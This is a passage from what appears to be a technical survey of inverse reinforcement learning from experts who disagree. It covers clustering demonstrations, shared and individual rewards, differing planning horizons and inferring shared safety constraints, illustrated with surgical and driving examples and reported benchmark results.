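| A | 5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

Group 1's rate of sharp entry rises from 60% to 77% after the first refit and to about 90% after a few more rounds. That final rate corresponds to a reward advantage of 2.2 points for sharp entry. Group 2 ends up with the same advantage for blunt entry.

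The sorting in this example can fail in two ways. If both groups start at 50%, every surgeon gets a probability of 0.5, both refits give the same answer, and the groups never separate. Sorting also needs several decisions from the same surgeon, because if the program had 20 unlabelled operations with one choice in each, it could not tell two groups from a single group of indifferent surgeons.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with puddles in the middle. One simulated expert always walked around the puddles and another ignored them. The program received 12 paths, five from the careful expert and seven from the other, and could sort them into up to five groups. It found two distinct policies and three copies of them. One path from the careless expert could have come from either expert, and after one round the program gave it a 0.3 probability of being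 the careful expert's.

The second test used a simulated motorway, on which one person imitated four drivers. Two avoided collisions and two hit every car, and within each pair one driver stayed on the road while the other didn't mind leaving it. The program was then given a new recording of the driver who avoided collisions but would leave the road, and had to drive the same way. Grouping the old recordings worked better than ignoring them or pooling them with the new one. Two careful surgeons would be much harder to separate than these drivers.

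### How many groups?

To set the number of techniques in advance, an engineer would already have to know a good deal about how the experts disagree. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the data determine the number. Their program goes through the recordings one at a time and proposes a group for each. It proposes an existing group with probability proportional to the number of other recordings in it, and a new group with probability proportional to a constant, $\alpha$. For example, if the other nine recordings are in groups of six and three and $\alpha=1$, it proposes the group of six with probability 0.6, the group of three with probability 0.3, and a new group with probability 0.1.

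A new group gets a reward drawn at random from a prior distribution. The program moves the recording to the proposed group if that group's reward explains it at least as well as the current group's reward does. If the proposed group's reward explains the recording only a quarter as well, the program makes the move with probability one quarter. It then adjusts each group's reward, partly at random and partly in the direction that better explains the group's members.

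Choi and Kim compared this method with EM on a simulated motorway with three artificial drivers. One was designed to drive fast in the left lane, one to drive fast in the right lane, and one to drive slowly and hit other cars. They used three recordings of 40 steps from each driver and averaged the results over ten sets of recordings.

| Method | Groups found (true number: 3) | Expected value difference |
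|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each recording | not applicable | 0.52 |
| EM, up to 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM, up to 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Unfixed number, uniform prior | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| Unfixed number, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.36 |

Given the correct number of groups, three, EM did nearly nine times worse than a program that didn't group the recordings at all. It had settled on poor solutions that merged different drivers, and it had no spare group to help it recover. An engineer using EM is therefore safer allowing too many groups than exactly the right number. A better starting point also helps. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) first sorts the recordings by their feature totals and starts EM from those groups. The paper proves that this gives nearly optimal rewards under certain conditions.

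Grouping recordings helps little when there are few of them. Choi and Kim tested two grouping methods on a grid of 64 squares with three different experts, varying the number of recordings per expert from two to twelve. With two recordings per expert, both methods did about as well as fitting each recording separately, and they did better only as the number grew. This is a problem for surgery, where a rare technique may have the fewest recordings.

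Choi and Kim's program also made mistakes on recordings of four people playing a *Mario Bros* game, three recordings each. It split one player's recordings into two groups, making five groups in all, and it put one of the coin collector's recordings with the all-round expert's. EM did worse even after 100 restarts. The learned rewards were still easy to interpret. The coin collector's group had a weight of 1.00 for collecting a coin and −0.81 for killing an enemy, which matches how that person played.

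Demonstrations in separate groups don't necessarily reflect different techniques. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2018) combines maximum-entropy IRL with clustering that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. The paper points out that separate groups may hint at a missing feature that would explain all the demonstrations. For instance, a program with no feature for scar tissue may split one surgeon's operations into two groups.

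### Experts who fit no group

When a new expert arrives, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues calculate the probability that she belongs to each existing group and average the groups' rewards, weighted by these probabilities. They show that acting on this average gives the highest expected reward if she belongs to one of the groups. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the method cannot represent an expert who belongs to none of the groups.

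Suppose nine recordings form one group of six and another of three. A new surgeon's recording has a probability of 0.001 under the larger group's reward, 0.002 under the smaller group's, and 0.05 under a reward fitted to her alone. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' rule weights the two groups' rewards by $6\times0.001$ and $3\times0.002$. These are equal, so it mixes the rewards half and half, although neither describes her. Choi and Kim's rule also includes her own reward, with weight $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, that reward gets 81% of the mixture.

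Her own reward has an unfair advantage here, because the program chose it to fit that recording, and a single recording may be unrepresentative. Choi and Kim's motorway test doesn't show how much this matters, because its new recordings came from the same three drivers as the recordings the program had already used.

Both rules end by averaging rewards, so they can fail in the same way as pooling. If a new driver in the obstacle example is equally likely to belong to either group, the two weights cancel and the reward is again the same whether or not the car hits the obstacle.

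### One shared reward and an individual part for each expert

Two surgeons who enter the abdomen differently both want to avoid injuring the bladder. A program that learns a separate reward for each group of surgeons has to learn this shared goal twice, while a program that learns one reward conditioned on the group can learn it once.

InfoGAIL (2017), an early example, builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which one network produces behaviour and another is trained to distinguish it from the experts'. InfoGAIL also gives the first network a hidden style code and rewards it for behaving in ways that reveal the code. Different codes then come to produce different styles without anyone labelling the demonstrations. But the result is a policy, and Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network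 Distillation*, note that such policies can fail completely after a small change in the environment.

Chen and colleagues learn rewards instead. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), gives each strategy $i$ the reward

$$r_i = r_0+\alpha_i\,\tilde r_i,$$

where $r_0$ is the task reward that all experts share, $\tilde r_i$ is the individual part, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight set by the engineer. The demonstrations must come with strategy labels. The formula alone doesn't determine the split, since the program could add any amount to $r_0$ and subtract it from every individual part. MSRD therefore penalises large individual parts, which pushes whatever the experts have in common into $r_0$.

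In the two-surgeon example, the weights for cutting and stretching were (−0.5, −1) for the surgeon who prefers sharp entry and (−1, −0.5) for her colleague. If $\alpha_i=1$ and the penalty grows with the square of the individual part, the shared weights are the average, (−0.75, −0.75), and the individual parts are (+0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, +0.25). Adding the shared weights to each individual part recovers each surgeon's reward exactly, which a pooled fit cannot do.

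Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on two simulated machines and compared it with adversarial IRL, the single-reward method it builds on. One machine was a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, with 20 strategies such as leaning left or leaning right. The other was a one-legged hopper that could move forward by hopping or crawling. On the pendulum, the correlation between the learned and true task rewards was 0.998 for MSRD and 0.51 for adversarial IRL. On the hopper, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89, respectively.

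The individual parts were less accurate. On the pendulum, their average correlation with the true strategic preferences was 0.779, compared with 0.635 when the baseline learned from each strategy separately (one-tailed $p=0.043$). Sixteen of the 20 individual rewards were highest for their own strategy. The test suited the method because Chen and colleagues created the strategies using the task reward plus a bonus for being different, which is the same sum that MSRD assumes.

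MSRD assumes that every expert is nearly optimal at the shared task. *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) drops this assumption with a method called REPRESENT. For each strategy, REPRESENT learns a rough reward and policy from the flawed demonstrations, adds increasing noise to the policy, and fits an S-shaped curve to the decline in performance. It then fits a shared reward and an individual part for each strategy to all the curves together, with an extra term that keeps the strategies' rewards distinct. Because the curves show which direction is worse, the learned reward can favour behaviour better than any demonstration.

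Xue and colleagues used two strategies per task and stopped training the artificial demonstrators early, so that they performed poorly.

| Simulated task | Correlation of shared reward with true reward: REPRESENT | Same: MSRD | Average score of demonstrations | Score of policy trained on REPRESENT's shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.949 | 0.551 | 1,393 | 1,692 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.929 | 0.709 | 1,208 | 3,540 |
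| Double pendulum | 0.999 | −0.303 | 1,040 | 9,351 |

Copying the pooled actions of both strategies did worse than the demonstrators on all three tasks, scoring 1,102 on the hopper. Other baselines did well on some tasks. One, which learns from flawed demonstrations of one strategy at a time, scored 9,290 and 9,315 on the double pendulum, almost the same as REPRESENT, but −256 on one of the half-cheetah strategies.

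Training on the shared reward did not always produce the best policy. On the hopper, a policy trained on the full reward for one strategy scored 2,893, compared with 1,692 for one trained on the shared part alone. But in a simulated kitchen, where people used a keyboard to make a robot arm push a kettle by its body or its handle, the policy trained on the shared reward beat both strategies.

These scores measure only success at the task, so a policy could improve them by abandoning its demonstrator's style. Removing the penalty on the individual parts raised the hopper's shared-reward score from 1,692 to 1,785 but lowered the scores of both individual strategies. REPRESENT also needs a strategy label for every demonstration. When Xue and colleagues added a third half-cheetah strategy, the shared-reward score fell from 3,540 to 2,901, though it was still more than double the demonstrators'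 average.

*Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the disagreement to experts' preferences among objectives. Its method, MOIQ, gives each expert a set of these preferences and a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and penalises differences between the experts' vectors. The two obstetricians would then have to agree on how much harm of each kind a given cut or stretch does, and could differ only in how much they mind each kind. Because the vectors agree, the program can apply them to preferences that no demonstrator had, so MOIQ is another way to handle newcomers. A separate network estimates the preferences behind unlabelled recordings. Yang and colleagues found MOIQ competitive when labels were few or noisy, and close to expert performance when every recording was labelled.

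*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) also produces policies for preferences between those of the demonstrators. It starts with two datasets, each reflecting a different preference, and compresses the resulting range of policies into one model whose user chooses the preference. The method beat other IRL methods on several simulated control tasks. In surgery, however, an intermediate policy might be the half-and-half entry that nobody has demonstrated. A shared reward doesn't exclude such behaviour, because a large enough individual part of the reward can outweigh the shared part. A constraint could exclude it, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* infers constraints from experts with different objectives.

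### When a minority technique looks like poor skill

MSRD's formula has another interpretation. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that demonstrator $i$ acts on the weights $w+\epsilon_i$ with precision $\beta_i$. Here $w$ is the true reward, $\epsilon_i$ is the demonstrator's error about it, and $\beta_i$ measures how consistently she follows her own version. Their method, IRLEED, estimates all three and then acts on $w$ alone. It also penalises large values of $\epsilon_i$, as MSRD penalises large individual parts. So the two methods fit almost the same sum, but MSRD keeps the individual part as a style and IRLEED discards it as a mistake. (The theorem about like-minded experts rests on the same sum, with independent noise in place of $\epsilon_i$.)

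Suppose ten equally competent obstetricians supply plenty of recordings. Nine have the weights (−0.5, −1) and choose sharp entry about 82% of the time. The tenth has the weights (−1, −0.5) and chooses blunt entry just as often. The reward a machine learns depends on what the engineer assumes about this difference.

| Assumption | Learned advantage of sharp over blunt entry | What happens to the tenth surgeon |
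|---|---|---|
| One reward, pooled data | 1.12 | She pulls the reward slightly towards blunt entry |
| Two groups | 1.5 and −1.5 | She has a group of her own |
| Shared reward plus individual styles | 1.2 shared, −1.5 for her in total | The machine can still use her technique |
| Shared reward plus individual errors | 1.2 | The machine discards her preference |
| Shared reward, different precision | 1.5 | The model treats her choices as random |

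(The shared rewards in the third and fourth rows assume a squared penalty, as before.)

The last row is the most severe case. With only one reward, the model's closest fit to a surgeon who reliably prefers blunt entry is $\beta=0$, which means she picks at random. IRLEED weights a demonstrator's influence on the shared reward in proportion to her precision, so at $\beta=0$ her recordings have no influence, even though she is exactly as consistent as her colleagues. If the surgeons were split five to five, two fits would be equally good, and the program's starting values would determine which half it treated as random. The full version of IRLEED can account for her choices through $\epsilon_i$ instead, but it still discards her technique.

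Discounting apparent errors is useful when they are actual errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five flawed demonstrators on a grid, each with 40 recordings, under 121 combinations of error and precision. On average, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better than those from maximum-entropy IRL. In a simulated moon landing with three error-prone and inconsistent demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while its closest single-reward counterpart scored 0.68 times as much. On two Atari games, using combined recordings of skilled human players and a trained program, IRLEED beat the same counterpart by 17%.

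For the grid, however, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's error independently around one true reward. Such data would rarely contain a coherent minority with a different, good technique. Choi and Kim's test also matched their method's assumptions, since they gave their experts separate rewards and then showed that a method for separate rewards could find them. Xue and colleagues did test a method outside its assumptions, and MSRD's correlation on their hopper was only 0.551 when the demonstrators were weak. Beliaev and Pedarsani's experiments don't include the reverse test, in which IRLEED would learn from competent experts who want different things. They also don't prove that IRLEED will find the true reward, because several values of $w$ fit the data equally well.

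### Declaring how good each expert is

An engineer can specify each demonstrator's skill instead of estimating it, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, where the engineer sets each demonstrator's limit.

Suppose that each of the ten surgeons always uses her favourite entry and that the rewards for the two entries must add up to 1. If the engineer declares all ten perfect, both entries get 0.5. If she declares the nine who use sharp entry perfect but allows the tenth a shortfall of 0.4, the method keeps every reward in which sharp entry is ahead by 0 to 0.4. It then chooses the reward that best separates the average demonstrator from random behaviour. That reward puts sharp entry ahead by the full 0.4, so the learned penalty on blunt entry equals the shortfall that the engineer specified.

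When nobody knows the right limits, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the learned reward's performance on validation data. That works if the validation data can show which behaviour is better. But if most of the data are sharp entries and success means agreeing with the surgeon, tightening the limits will favour the majority's technique.

The method does best when experts have different gaps in their knowledge. In one test, a small language model learned to judge arithmetic solutions from five demonstrators, each of whom used one of five tools correctly and the other four wrongly. The learned reward ranked a perfect solution above one with at most one wrong tool call 70% of the time on average, and this rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. A maximum-entropy baseline scored 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward,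 because most demonstrations of any given tool were wrong. However, every tool had one correct use, so the demonstrators never disagreed about technique.

### The same reward over different horizons

Experts can also share a reward and act competently but behave differently because they plan different distances ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of taking intensive-care patients off a ventilator. A doctor who does this aggressively may give more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition, which corresponds to a smaller discount factor.

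Suppose one option gives 5 points at once and another gives 10 points after five steps. An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 values the later points at $10\times0.9^5\approx5.9$ and waits. An expert with a discount factor of 0.8 values them at about 3.3 and takes the 5 points. If the program uses a factor of 0.9 for both, no single reward explains their choices. The impatient expert's choice would imply that the early option is worth more than 59% of the later one before discounting, when the true figure is 50%.

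Earlier proofs that two experts' behaviour can determine their shared reward assumed that the engineer knew their discount factors. Yao and colleagues show that if she gets them wrong, either no reward reproduces the experts' behaviour, which reveals the mistake, or exactly one does (up to an added constant) and it may be the wrong one. In a small test problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors the researchers tried had a reward that fitted perfectly, but about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

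Adding a third expert removed the ambiguity. Yao and colleagues tried discount factors at intervals of 0.01 in three test problems with three experts each, and only the true factors allowed any reward to fit. Each extra expert adds more equations than unknowns, so wrong factors are less likely to fit. However, the search used the experts' exact policies, and more combinations would fit with a limited number of recordings.

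Yao and colleagues present two learning algorithms. The one based on linear programming is faster but is not guaranteed to find the true discount factors. In one problem it estimated them at roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. These values were wrong but in the right order, which is enough to tell which expert is the most patient. Both algorithms assume that the experts share a single reward, and Yao and colleagues leave experts who differ in both reward and horizon to future work.

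## Learning the limits that all experts share

A constraint is a limit that behaviour must respect whatever else an expert prefers, so an expert's individual preferences cannot outweigh it as they can outweigh a shared reward. Two obstetricians may disagree about cutting and stretching but agree that nobody should endanger the bladder. Several researchers therefore propose that a learner should infer each expert's preferences separately from the limits the experts share. The learner may then follow any preference, provided it stays within those limits.

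### Why a limit is not just a large penalty

Give each action a cost $c(s,a)$ as well as a reward. The expected cost of a policy is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;\pi\right],$$

and the limit requires $J(\pi)\le\xi$ for some threshold $\xi$. A task may have several costs, each with its own threshold. If costs are never negative and $\xi=0$, the limit is hard, which means that an expert who respects it never does the costly thing at all.

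Chou, Berenson and Ozay were among the first to infer a limit shared across tasks, in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018). They objected to treating limits as penalties, because an observer then cannot tell whether a demonstrator took a detour to avoid the penalty or because she preferred that route.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that penalties can also fail outright. The proof carries over to surgery. Suppose a hospital lets surgeons use each of the two types of abdominal entry on at most half of their patients, so an even split is the only permitted policy. Any reward that makes an even split optimal must score the two entries equally. But under that reward, using sharp entry on every patient is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

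The problem is harder with two experts. One surgeon may be indifferent between the entries while the other values blunt entry 1 point higher, but the hospital's rule makes both surgeons use the two entries equally often. The penalty would have to be the same for both entries to explain the first surgeon's behaviour, but 1 point higher for blunt entry to explain her colleague's, so no single penalty can explain both. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, address this by scaling the penalty differently for each task.

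### Why a mixture of safe experts is safe

Lindner and colleagues' own method, CoCoRL, rests on a short proof. Assume that the cost is a weighted sum of the features, $c=u\cdot\phi$, so that $J(\pi)=u\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ are the policy's feature expectations. Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the experts', with weights $\lambda_i\ge0$ that add up to 1. If every expert respects the limit, then

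$$J(\bar\pi)=u\cdot\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mu(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i J(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi=\xi,$$

so $\bar\pi$ respects it too. The proof needs neither the cost weights $u$ nor the threshold $\xi$, and the experts may have any rewards and may even be bad at their job, as long as they are safe.

CoCoRL plots each expert's feature expectations as a point and takes the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of those points. It uses the linear inequalities that define the hull as the inferred limits, then looks for the policy inside the hull that scores highest under a new reward. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is certain to be safe, because any policy outside the hull breaks some possible limits that all the experts respect.

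The guarantee concerns average cost, so it does not rule out single bad runs. A limit of one harsh braking per trip on average allows 99 smooth trips followed by one with 100 harsh brakings. Under the uniform mixture, each run is one that some expert might have produced, so any hard limit that all the experts respect still holds. But CoCoRL only requires a policy's averages to match those of some mixture of the experts, and a policy can match them while doing things that no expert does.

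The proof also doesn't cover a machine that switches between experts halfway through or averages their actions, as the car that drives into the obstacle does. With $y$ as the only feature, CoCoRL's hull includes that car too, because a collision cost isn't a multiple of $y$, which violates the proof's assumption about costs.

### Two drivers and the room they leave

A safety margin is the distance, time or force left between what someone does and what would cause harm. Two hypothetical drivers are each following another car. Driver A travels at 30 m/s and stays 60 m behind, so she would reach the other car's current position in 2 seconds. Driver B travels at 15 m/s and stays 20 m behind, a gap of 1.33 seconds. Assume that a following driver takes one second to react and then brakes exactly as hard as the car in front, so a gap of less than one second is dangerous.

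| Behaviour | Speed | Gap | Gap in seconds | Reserve beyond one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 30 m/s | 60 m | 2.00 | 30 m |
| Driver B | 15 m/s | 20 m | 1.33 | 5 m |
| Average of A and B | 22.5 m/s | 40 m | 1.78 | 17.5 m |
| A's speed with B's gap | 30 m/s | 20 m | 0.67 | −10 m |
| B's speed with A's gap | 15 m/s | 60 m | 4.00 | 45 m |

The average is safe, but combining A's speed with B's gap is not. A program that learns a separate limit for each feature can end up with that combination. If the experts drive at up to 30 m/s and leave gaps as small as 20 m, the program will allow both at once.

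Averaging works here because the safe set is convex: a straight line between any two safe points stays within the set. A combination of speed and gap is safe if it has at least one metre of gap for each metre per second of speed, and the average of two safe combinations is also safe. The set remains convex even if the driver must be able to stop before a stationary obstacle, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The gap needed at the average of two speeds is therefore less than the average of the gaps needed at the two original speeds.

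The safe set at an amber light isn't convex. One driver brakes and stops at the line, while another keeps going and clears the junction. A car that averages their final positions stops in the middle of the junction.

Convexity doesn't help if the program checks only long-run averages. A car that spends half its time at A's speed with B's gap, and the other half at B's speed with A's gap, averages 22.5 m/s and 40 m. An even mixture of the two drivers has the same averages, so with speed and gap as its only features, CoCoRL would accept the car, even though it spends half its time 0.67 seconds behind another vehicle. Adding a feature that counts the moments when the gap is under one second would rule this out, because both drivers score 0 on it and so every policy in the hull must too. As with $y^2$ in the obstacle example, someone has to think of the feature beforehand.

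Even a safe average shrinks the more cautious driver's reserve. At 30 m/s, A left 60 m, which gave her a reserve of 30 m. At the same speed, the averaged gap of 1.78 seconds leaves about 53 m and a reserve of 23 m. If the machine treats B's 1.33 seconds as the limit, it leaves 40 m and a reserve of 10 m. A may have had a reason for the extra room. If she drives a loaded lorry that needs 1.8 seconds, she needs 54 m at that speed, so the averaged gap is too short.

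A program that maximises a reward also tends to go up to its limits. Driver B may leave 1.33 seconds only on a clear, dry road and more on other days. If the program learns 1.33 seconds as the limit and its reward favours short gaps, it will leave 1.33 seconds on every trip, even when B would leave more.

### How CoCoRL did in simulation

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three ways of using ordinary IRL. One fits a reward to each demonstration separately and adds the average of those rewards to the reward for the new task. They first tested the methods on grids of 100 squares, ten of which the machine could visit only a limited number of times. Over 100 random grids, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, which got closer to the best safe policy as it received more demonstrations. None of the IRL methods learned safe policies, not even one that had the demonstrators' true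 rewards.

They then simulated a crossroads, using programs as demonstrators. The programs had different destinations and driving preferences but shared the same limits. Cars trained by IRL usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other vehicles when these limits conflicted with the reward. CoCoRL's cars stayed safe and earned high rewards with about 200 demonstrations. In some runs, particularly when the hull was small, CoCoRL found no policy inside it, so the car stood still before the junction and earned nothing. Standing still was safe in this simulation but would be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

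Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay what experts have already done, so the learner may do very badly on a new task. They are partly right, because CoCoRL rules out any policy outside the hull, even a harmless one. But the hull restricts a policy's average features, not its individual moves. In one of Lindner and colleagues' tests, the program learned to drive straight across safely and well from examples of only left and right turns.

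### Inferring a limit from what nobody did

Kim and colleagues infer limits from the rewards that experts pass up. If a shortcut would bring a high reward and an expert doesn't take it, the shortcut is probably off limits. Their program trains a policy to get as much reward as possible within its current guess at the limits, and compares that policy with the expert. It then changes the guess to penalise whatever the policy does and the expert doesn't, and repeats the process. They prove that, with enough repetitions, this produces a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true limits hardly more often than the expert does.

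With only one task, the program may forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step through one incurred a penalty. Given demonstrations of a single route, the program inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten possible tasks. Learning ten sets of walls separately and then averaging them did not work either, nor did taking the highest value for each square. Fitting a single set of walls to all ten tasks at once roughly recovered the maze.

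So variety among demonstrations, which causes trouble for a pooled reward, helps in learning limits, because each different route shows that more squares are safe. But Kim and colleagues' condition for exact recovery requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, which would be 180 on a grid of 36 squares with five actions each. Each expert must also be pressing against the limit.

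The program also has to know each task's reward, which is a serious problem when experts disagree on technique. Suppose one surgeon prefers blunt entry and her colleague prefers sharp entry. If the program scores her by her colleague's reward, she appears to have passed up a higher reward, and the program may infer that sharp entry is forbidden. The main method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) has the same problem. It learns from safe recordings how the machine moves, generates nearby behaviour that would earn more, and treats that behaviour as unsafe. But if the reward is wrong, that behaviour may be safe. The method doesn't require anyone to carry out dangerous actions, and in simulated robot tasks it recovered limits better than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings.

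*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the experts' preferences and their shared limits together. Its method, MOCI, sorts unlabelled recordings into groups by expectation-maximisation and fits a maximum-entropy reward to each group. It then looks for limits among the squares that nobody visited. Forbidding one of these squares removes some paths from the sum $Z(w)$, which makes the recorded paths more probable. MOCI repeatedly forbids the square that raises this probability most, until the improvement falls below a threshold.

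The paper tests MOCI on a grid of 36 squares with ten recordings from a simulated expert who prefers grass and ten from one who prefers rocks. Neither expert can enter water. From the 20 shuffled recordings, MOCI inferred both preferences and marked the water squares as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden several harmless squares that neither expert had visited.

Suppose, for example, that three routes have equal rewards, each passes through a square the others don't, and the recordings use only two of them. Forbidding the third raises the probability of each recorded route from one third to one half, an improvement of $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$ per recording. MOCI forbids the route if the threshold is 0.05 but not if it is 0.5. Because MOCI measures the improvement per recording, the result is the same for two recordings as for twenty. Yet if the route is open, the probability that no recording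 uses it is 44% with two recordings and 0.03% with twenty.

The paper also reports what happened when MOCI treated all the demonstrators as having one preference, averaged over 50 random sets of recordings.

| Measure | One preference for everybody | Two preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden squares that were truly off limits | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| Share of truly off-limits squares found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
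| Share of harmless squares wrongly forbidden | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Separating the experts helped very little, and the differences were much smaller than the variation between sets of recordings. One reason is that both versions choose from the same list of unvisited squares. An engineer who wants only the shared limits may therefore not need to sort the experts first, at least when the limits are hard and the grid is small. MOCI cannot represent softer limits, such as a speed limit that drivers occasionally exceed, and the engineer must specify how many types of expert there are.

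### False prohibitions and missed ones

A learned limit can forbid something harmless or allow something dangerous. To avoid the second error, CoCoRL forbids everything outside the hull. Chou and colleagues' method instead identifies only places that must be dangerous.

Suppose an expert could take a straight path across three squares but makes a detour. If she cares only about distance, at least one of the three squares is dangerous. If a colleague on another errand safely crosses the first and third, the second must be dangerous. Chou and colleagues' program generates many paths like the straight one, which the experts would have preferred had they been safe, and searches for an assignment of safe and unsafe squares that fits them all. The method only works if we know what each expert is trying to minimize, however. If the first expert made the detour because she likes grass, all three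 squares could be safe.

Between what is certainly safe and what is certainly dangerous there is usually a large area that no demonstration covers. Whether to forbid a doubtful action depends on the consequences. Let $p$ be the probability that it is dangerous, $H$ the harm if it is, and $B$ the benefit lost by avoiding it needlessly. Forbidding it is better when

$$p>\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the machine should forbid a route when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds about 1%. In the example with three routes, suppose that each route starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous. After two recordings in which nobody uses the third route, the probability that it is dangerous rises to 20%. The route is probably harmless, but it is still sensible to forbid it. If the harm only equals the benefit, the threshold is 50% and the machine should leave the route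 open.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) builds this compromise into the learning. Its algorithm gives each action a value that combines expected reward with an assessment of safety, so a large enough reward can justify a potentially unsafe action. This suits minor harms, but it turns the limit back into a penalty.

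Collecting better demonstrations can reduce both kinds of error. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) use the program's uncertainty about the limits to choose new starting points and goals, then request demonstrations between them. This recovered limits more accurately than choosing tasks at random, both in simulations and on real hardware. In surgery, though, nobody can ask for a patient with a particular anatomy, and asking an expert to approach a suspected limit may be dangerous.

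### When experts disagree about the limit

Two experts who agree on what counts as harm can still appear to have different limits because their equipment differs. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning recovers, at best, the situations from which the demonstrator can no longer avoid harm. This set is larger than the set of harmful situations. For example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to stop from 30 m/s, while a lorry that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 m. If both are 70 m from a fallen tree at that speed and cannot steer round it, only the car can stop in time. Limits learned from car drivers would let the lorry get too close, so an engineer has to adjust them for the machine that will use them.

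*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that all experts respect the same limits. The program estimates which situations and actions are typical of each type of expert and assigns each whole recording to the type it fits best. It then learns a separate set of limits for each type, trains policies within those limits, and repeats the process. On grids of 49 squares with two or three types of expert, methods that did not separate the types recovered only one type's limits.

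They also simulated two types of robot, one moving forwards and the other backwards, with opposite limits on where they could go. The table shows how often the learned policies broke each type's true limit.

| Simulated robot | One limit for both types | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
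| Walker (two legs) | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

Separate limits did better, but the swimmer and the walker still broke them far too often for uses where the limit protects a person. Qiao and colleagues also ran a preliminary test based on recordings from German motorways, with one type of car keeping at least 20 m from other vehicles and another at least 40 m. Under the learned policies, the first type stayed more than 20 m away and the second mostly stayed more than 40 m away. Neither distance is adequate at every speed, since a 20 m limit allows driver A's speed with driver B's gap.

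MOCI would explain two such groups of drivers by different preferences within a shared limit, whereas Qiao and colleagues' method would explain them by different limits. Recordings of ordinary driving may fit both explanations equally well. Telling them apart requires changing what the driver stands to gain. A driver who merely prefers 40 m will drive closer if she has a good enough reason, such as reaching a hospital, while one who treats 40 m as a limit will not.

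The mixture proof shows what happens if a program ignores the disagreement. If expert $i$ has her own threshold $\xi_i$, the same steps give only

$$J(\bar\pi)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_i.$$

Suppose one expert accepts at most one close pass per 100 km and another accepts five. An even mixture of their driving may then have three close passes per 100 km, three times the stricter expert's limit. CoCoRL can also choose the weights $\lambda_i$, so if close passes save time, it can put all the weight on the second expert and have five. Its guarantee is therefore only as strict as the least cautious expert's limit. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that assuming safe demonstrations is a main limitation, and experts who disagree about the limit also disagree about which demonstrations are safe.

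Some disagreements are about how serious a breach is. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) points out that avoiding a pedestrian matters more than avoiding a tree branch, and that some limits depend on the user. In its method, a person sorts demonstrations into ranked groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and states roughly how far apart the groups are. The program then infers a penalty for each kind of breach that fits those gaps. The rankings record how strongly a person objects to a breach, which recordings of good practice don't, but they require examples of bad practice. Two experts may also rank the same examples differently.

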